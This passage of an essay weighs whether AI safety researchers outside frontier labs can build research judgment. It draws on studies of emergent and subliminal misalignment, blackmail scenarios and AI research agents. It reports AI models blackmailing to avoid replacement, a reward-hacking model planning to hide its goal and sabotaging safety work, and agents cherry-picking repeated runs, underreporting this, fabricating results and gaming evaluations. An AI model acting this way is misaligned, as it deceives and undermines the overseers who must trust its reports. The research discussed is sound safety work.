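The student preferred owls about 60% of the time, according to 80,000 Hours. Evans says the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student descend from the same model. This is evidence against a hidden code for owls in the numbers, because a model from another company should have learned such a code too, since all these models read much the same text during their original training. His best guess is that a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers a model produces, and that a student with the same starting point can imitate those numbers by changing in the same way,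 which makes it like owls more.

This experiment was also inexpensive. Evans mentions about 10,000 lists. If each were 100 tokens long, training GPT-4.1 once on the resulting million tokens would cost about $25. The researchers also found the effect in tiny networks that recognize handwritten digits, which need very little computing power.

However, it is unclear whether this paper counts as outside research. Anthropic lists it among its fellows' projects, so one of the company's mentors may have pitched the idea, but Evans, who doesn't work for Anthropic, counts it among his own team's papers. The paper is evidence that an important experiment can be cheap, but not that someone without a lab's mentors would have thought of it.

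Subliminal learning has been less dependable than emergent misalignment. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), giving the teacher an instruction produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and the instruction failed to pass on a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites a later study in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects. Google DeepMind's alignment team saw a related effect in its Gemini models, which tended to insist that it could not be 2026. The habit passed from one model to another even though the team had filtered out examples of it. Evans suspects that the filtered data contained subtle clues in its meaning, because the two models didn't share a starting point.

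### What only a lab could do

The original insecure-code experiment was artificial, since no company would deliberately train its assistant to sabotage customers' programs. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested whether ordinary training could have the same effect. As Evans describes their 2025 study, they trained a Claude model with the company's usual reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. Its written reasoning included plans to hide its real goal from the user. When the researchers used it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

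An outside researcher could do much of this. They could write coding tasks with loopholes and train an open-weight model on them, and by the earlier estimate a small run with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $7,300. But they couldn't add the loopholes to the training that Anthropic uses for its own models. So they could show that learning to cheat can make a model misaligned, but not that this happens under a frontier lab's real methods. The second finding matters more to a company deciding whether to change its training.

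Another Anthropic study began with a problem that people outside the lab could observe. In an earlier project, Anthropic's fellows had placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where some of them resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior in Claude and tried to remove it.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. Its misbehavior rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations less like the test, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, though they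 contained only one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader behavioral assessment.

| Step | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|
| Show that Claude sometimes resorts to blackmail | Yes, through the API |
| Find out what Claude's safety training had lacked | No, because it requires knowing what was in the training data |
| Write the conversations about ethical dilemmas | Yes, with any capable model |
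| Retrain Claude Sonnet 4, or the version of it from before chat training | No, but they could retrain an open-weight model |
| Check that the improvement survives reinforcement learning | Only with their own training tasks |
| Use the method in a new Claude model and watch what happens | No |

The second step in the table probably matters most for judgment. Kutasov and colleagues knew that almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools such as email, so they could guess that Claude had never learned how to behave when it could act by itself. An outsider with equally good intuition might have had the same idea but could not have checked it against the training data.

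Training on the central experiment's advice conversations, which came to 3 million tokens, would cost about $1 with Qwen3-8B or $96 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, plus the cost of writing the conversations. Anthropic's researchers mostly used simple fine-tuning because it let them quickly try many versions of the data, and they ran most of their experiments on Claude's smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. They have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, though they saw improvements when they applied the methods to later production models.

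Evans's group also lacks this access. He wants to know when training a model to do one good thing makes it better in general, but says this is harder for his team to study without the labs' tools for the later stages of training. This limits what the group can find out, but nothing in the interview suggests that it has made the group worse at judging which questions are worth studying.

Researchers with a lab's tools can still miss a problem. Labs use "helpful-only" models to see how dangerous a model could be without its safeguards. According to Evans, some of Anthropic's had malicious tendencies of their own that the people using them hadn't noticed. Open-ended questions might have revealed these tendencies.

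### Do small models mislead?

Outside researchers do most of their cheap experiments on small models, and critics worry that this gives them the wrong intuitions about large ones. This could easily have happened in the experiments on insecure code. GPT-4o mini, the scaled-down version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, so a researcher who could afford only that model would probably have seen nothing interesting and moved on.

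*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on size. Across 13 models trained on insecure code, larger ones tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.89. The relationship comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no effect. The paper cites an earlier study by Dickson and colleagues that found no significant relationship among models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so a researcher who compared only small models would have seen no sign that size mattered. In another study it cites, which trained models on bad medical advice, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with at most 9% for one with 8 billion.

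Evans thinks that a model has to understand why the behavior is bad, which means recognizing the flaw in the code and realizing that the user hasn't asked for it and may not notice it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support from simplified tasks, where misalignment spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this idea would also explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a middle-sized model that specializes in code, showed one of the strongest effects in the original study.

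Small models can also make a problem look worse than it is. Evans says that older, weaker models such as Llama 3 often drifted into a different personality mid-conversation. Newer models do this less, partly because the labs have worked hard to prevent it. Someone who spent 2024 studying Llama 3 might now put too much effort into this problem.

But the main finding did carry over to both weaker models and Claude. Researchers later found that other training data, such as bad medical advice, causes emergent misalignment in weaker models too, so people with small budgets can study it. Anthropic found the same kind of effect in its own training of Claude. These cases suggest, as a rough rule, that an effect seen in a small model is worth checking for in a larger one, but that its absence in a small model is only weak evidence that it won't occur in a large one, especially when the behavior depends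 on understanding something difficult.

The insecure-code team avoided the problem because it could train GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, through OpenAI's API. Newcomers can no longer do that, but they could still make the discovery with a large open-weight model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, showed the strongest effect of the 13 models. A round on Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $210, so newcomers could run most of their experiments on small models and occasionally check a very large one. Their intuition is at greater risk if they never make that check.

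### The projects nobody hears about

Famous results are a poor guide to how often small projects succeed. If outside researchers ran 1,000 projects in a year, lab staff ran 200, and each group had two famous successes, their lists of successes would look equally impressive, but the lab projects would have succeeded five times as often. Nobody knows the real numbers. Most failed projects end in an abandoned folder or a little-read blog post, and some of the researchers behind them may have had poor judgment because they had run too few experiments.

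The labs also keep their failures hidden, along with some of their successes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. A comparison of published work would therefore miss failures on both sides and some good research from the labs.

The two famous results show that some people can develop the judgment for important alignment research without a frontier lab's compute. They don't show that most outsiders have that judgment, or that larger budgets wouldn't improve it. Fellowship programs could provide better evidence by publishing a list of every project their fellows started, with its cost and outcome. That would at least show how many low-budget projects are started for each one that produces a good result.

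### Should a researcher join a lab to gain judgment?

Besides colleagues and compute, a lab gives researchers a chance that outsiders rarely get to learn whether their ideas work in a product that people use. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on those scenarios. The researchers could compare the two approaches in real models and apply what they learned to the next ones. This gave them feedback on their strategic judgment, which is the hardest kind of feedback to get.

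Outside researchers may not learn whether a lab uses the methods they helped develop. In 2025, Evans's group worked with Anthropic on persona vectors, a way of finding and adjusting traits such as flattery inside a model. When the interviewer asked whether Anthropic now uses the technique to align its models, Evans said he didn't know. He knew only what the company had made public, that it tracks similar internal signals in new models. An Anthropic employee could presumably find out whether the company uses the technique and whether it has helped.

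Joining a lab doesn't guarantee a large share of its compute. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anywhere near that much. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

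In a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One of the team's researchers said that most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for profitable work.

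The team still had a lot of compute by outside standards. The New Yorker estimated that the promised 20% might have been worth more than $1 billion. Very roughly, 1% to 2% would then have been worth $50 million to $100 million over four years, or $500,000 to $1 million a year for each of the team's 25 or so members. A fellow with $15,000 a month has $180,000 a year. Older chips would narrow the gap, but the team probably had several times as much compute per person as the best-funded fellows, and felt short of it because it wanted to run much larger experiments. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. That is a limit on output, and it doesn't show whether the team's judgment suffered.

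Access to compute also differs between employees. Some people at AI companies told Transformer that they had little more than academics do. Companies don't routinely publish how they divide their compute, so an applicant can't easily find out in advance how much they would get. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. Until companies do that, it would be sensible for an applicant to ask team members how many experiments they ran last month and how often they were refused chips.

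A lab can also narrow what its researchers think is worth trying. The former OpenAI employee said the company's review process influenced which projects people took on, since few wanted to spend months on a paper they might not be able to publish. After disbanding the Superalignment team, OpenAI's leaders said they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Employees who disagreed with this priority would have had fewer chances to test their judgment.

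Working outside a lab only partly protects researchers from the labs' influence. Safety researchers at labs and nonprofits often live in the same few cities, share friends and depend on the same small circle of funders. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Nanda has himself lost faith in fully reverse-engineering neural networks, which suggests that Hendrycks had a point about at least the more ambitious versions of that work. An independent researcher who gets their ideas from the same conversations as lab staff may make the same mistakes.

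## Do researchers still learn when AI agents run the experiments?

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who ran their own experiments, and fewer researchers now do. They can describe an experiment to an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself, and it will write the code, start the runs, fix the crashes and summarize the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's software by May 2026, and one employee hadn't written any code for about five months.

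Delegating experiments to AI agents could improve researchers' judgment by letting them see many more results, but they also do less of the work themselves. When a prediction fails, a researcher who wrote and debugged the code has some idea whether the cause was faulty reasoning, a bug or bad luck. If they have only read a summary, they have to ask the agent, which may have introduced the bug itself.

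Researchers may also stop looking at the data. A person who read twenty examples of each kind could notice the difference in length that distorted the study of how quickly misaligned models recover, but a graph of the results wouldn't reveal it. A researcher with an agent can still read the examples, but with fifty other results waiting, they may not bother. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

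### When labor is cheap, money matters more

Anthropic observes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. This changes who can learn the most. Suppose an experiment takes four hours by hand, so a researcher can finish 40 in a month of 160 working hours. With agents, a researcher is limited by how many results they can think about properly, estimated earlier at 200 a month. Suppose the agent's fees add $10 to each experiment. The table shows how many experiments a researcher could run each month, doing some by hand when that allows more experiments on the same budget. The $210 experiment is a round of fine-tuning and testing with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

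| Monthly budget | $20 experiments, by hand | $20 experiments, with agents | $210 experiments, by hand | $210 experiments, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| $15,000 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 69 |
| $100,000 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 200 |

When researchers run experiments by hand, a fellow with $15,000 a month gets as many results from the large model as someone with $100,000, because both run out of time before money. With agents, the richer researcher gets almost three times as many as the fellow. A researcher with $1,000 gains very little from agents at either price. So agents can widen the gap between the labs and everyone else even if they make nobody worse off.

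Agents also reduce another of the labs' advantages, their engineers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found out why four rented machines kept crashing and fixed them without help. Outsiders who could never have run a large model across many chips may now be able to. For people with some money but no engineering team, that could matter more than the extra fees.

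When AI agents make labor abundant, good judgment also becomes more valuable. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and a bad choice wastes compute that another idea could have used.

### What people learn when an AI helps

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how AI help affects learning. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could supply complete, correct code for both programs. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

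The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with the assistant finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

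The difference was largest on questions about debugging. Participants without the assistant had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them alone. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they had used it:

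| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
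| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, and the other twelve about 33%. These figures imply that the group without AI averaged about 66%, so people who used the assistant to understand the code seem to have learned as much as people without it. However, the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who used it to understand the code may have known this kind of programming better to begin with.

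Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions. In both cases, as with Trio, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work.

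The trial suggests that people tend not to learn the part of a job they hand over. But it tested learning with a quiz about Trio, a programming library, which is very different from testing research judgment. Participants took the quiz almost immediately after first using Trio, and nobody asked them what experiment they would run next. If an agent can always write the Trio code, a researcher who never learns Trio hasn't lost much.

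The effect on research judgment should therefore depend on what a researcher delegates. The experts in *TasteVal* had an agent write all their code, but they still chose and interpreted every experiment, so they practised judgment throughout. Someone who asks an agent to find out whether an idea works, then reads its conclusion, gets almost no practice. Debugging is harder to classify because it resembles engineering, yet working out why a program gives the wrong answer is good preparation for working out why an experiment does.

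Newcomers have more to lose than experienced researchers. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes between experts who get worse because they stop practising and novices who never become good. Nanda and Perez learned to run experiments before agents could do it for them, while someone starting a fellowship now may never have debugged a training run. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they studied did, because people using agents need to think less about what to ask.

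This would be hard to test over a whole fellowship. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to prevent this, and enforcing the rule would be much harder over three months than over an hour.

Researchers may also learn less from their colleagues. An Anthropic employee said people used to ask each other for small favors, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration." The laser builders learned through this kind of contact what their instructions had left out. A junior researcher who asks a colleague about a broken script might hear that the whole experiment is a bad idea, but an agent told only to fix the script may never mention that.

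### Hundreds of experiments and two rejections

Agents make it possible to test whether running many experiments is enough to produce good judgment. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

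For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in API credits and separate credits for chips. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference without seeing the human researchers' findings. Those researchers then reviewed its work.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. But they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes:

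| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes research publishable | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Added caveats when AI reviewers found serious flaws, instead of designing better experiments |
| Failure to leave dead ends | Never started again; one agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent days defending a negative result |
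| Poor awareness of time and money | Left more than half the API credits unspent; one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five |
| Forgetting instructions | Exceeded the page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore |

More compute would probably not have fixed either paper. The reviewers mainly objected to the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the opposite budget problem and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying different ideas, which left little to test the best one properly. The result had many of the same flaws.

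Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. More importantly, they didn't give any human newcomers the same six days. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and a beginner with only six days might also have settled on a weak idea.

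### More runs can make a result worse

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a clearer measure of success. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, 75 times as much as each attempt in *TasteVal*, and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. The baseline was a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it.

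Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

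The best experts in *TasteVal* repeated runs for the opposite reason, to learn how large a difference they should ignore. If chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. An agent or person with a bigger budget can repeat the run more often and get a more impressive false result.

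Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still didn't match its score. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 stopped trying to reproduce the method after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that agents still have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work. Those tasks differed from the training test, so they don't show whether the newest models would do better on it.

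Misleading reports are a particular problem for people who delegate. *TasteVal*'s participants could rely on a score from data they never saw, but most open-ended research has no such score. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied follow-up questions from their unpublished work, and nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that didn't match its records. Researchers need debugging skill to catch such errors, the skill that suffered most in the Trio trial.

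Agents do much better when they have a reliable score to aim for. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

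With a score like that, an agent can make up for mediocre guesses by trying many of them. But according to The Decoder, the winning method produced no statistically significant improvement in Anthropic's production model, and the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation.

### What agents can't tell us about people

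A person's brain changes as they run experiments, but an agent's weights normally stay the same throughout a project. The agent can learn only by keeping earlier results in its context or writing notes, and it may lose track of these on a long project, just as Kirgis and colleagues found that agents lost track of their instructions. The failures therefore show that running many experiments doesn't guarantee good judgment, but not that people would fail to learn from the same experiments.

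In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the models could write down lessons between games but didn't improve over 30 games. People do improve, though they can need dozens of games to master the game. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, now scores above the median human on average, but that isn't evidence that it learns from one game to the next. Epoch AI also found that many of the model's perfect scores depended on one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

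Models can acquire judgment from results when training changes their weights. Wen and colleagues' model improved this way without running any experiments. Kirgis's agents ran hundreds of experiments, but their weights stayed the same, so the outcomes didn't change the model that would make the next decision.

Researchers may learn little if they delegate too much. If an agent chooses an experiment, runs it, interprets the result and chooses the next one, the lessons go into the agent's notes. The researcher who receives the final report may have learned from only one of the 500 experiments they are responsible for. A larger compute budget would then improve their output without doing much for their judgment. They could avoid this by predicting the result of each important run and looking at some of the raw results, but their attention would again limit how fast they could learn.

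### Borrowing a model's judgment

Outside researchers might not need to develop all their own judgment if models can supply some of it. Anthropic tested whether models can do this, using records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were shown only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

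Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher was wrong, which made the human choices easy to beat. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

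The two figures together show how much a researcher should rely on such advice. Suppose that a share *w* of their decisions are bad ones, and that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. The model's suggestion would then be better than theirs this often:

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This reaches 50% only when *w* is about 68%. A researcher who makes good choices more than a third of the time should therefore not follow the model every time. The advice would be most useful to someone who can't find a better direction but can tell when they are stuck, and so knows when to take it.

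The judge was itself a Claude model and may have favored suggestions that resembled its own, though the 20% figure is some evidence that it didn't simply prefer Claude. The sessions were mostly about the next step in an investigation, so they measured tactical judgment. Models seem less useful for choosing safety projects, since even the best model in *TASTE* was worse than other researchers at predicting researchers' preferences.

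Asking a model for advice costs much less than running experiments. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, sending 20,000 tokens of notes and getting a 2,000-token reply costs about 30 cents, or 80 cents if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. But researchers outside the labs may not get the best advice available. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who in August were still trying to get access for their experiments. Lab staff can also consult models before release.

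A researcher could use this advice to improve their judgment by writing down what they would do next before asking the model. If the model suggests something different, they could sometimes run both experiments and see which was more informative. This takes more compute than following the model, but it gives them practice and shows them when its advice is reliable. It would also help them keep some ideas of their own. If hundreds of outside researchers ask the same two or three models what to try next, many will probably try the same things.
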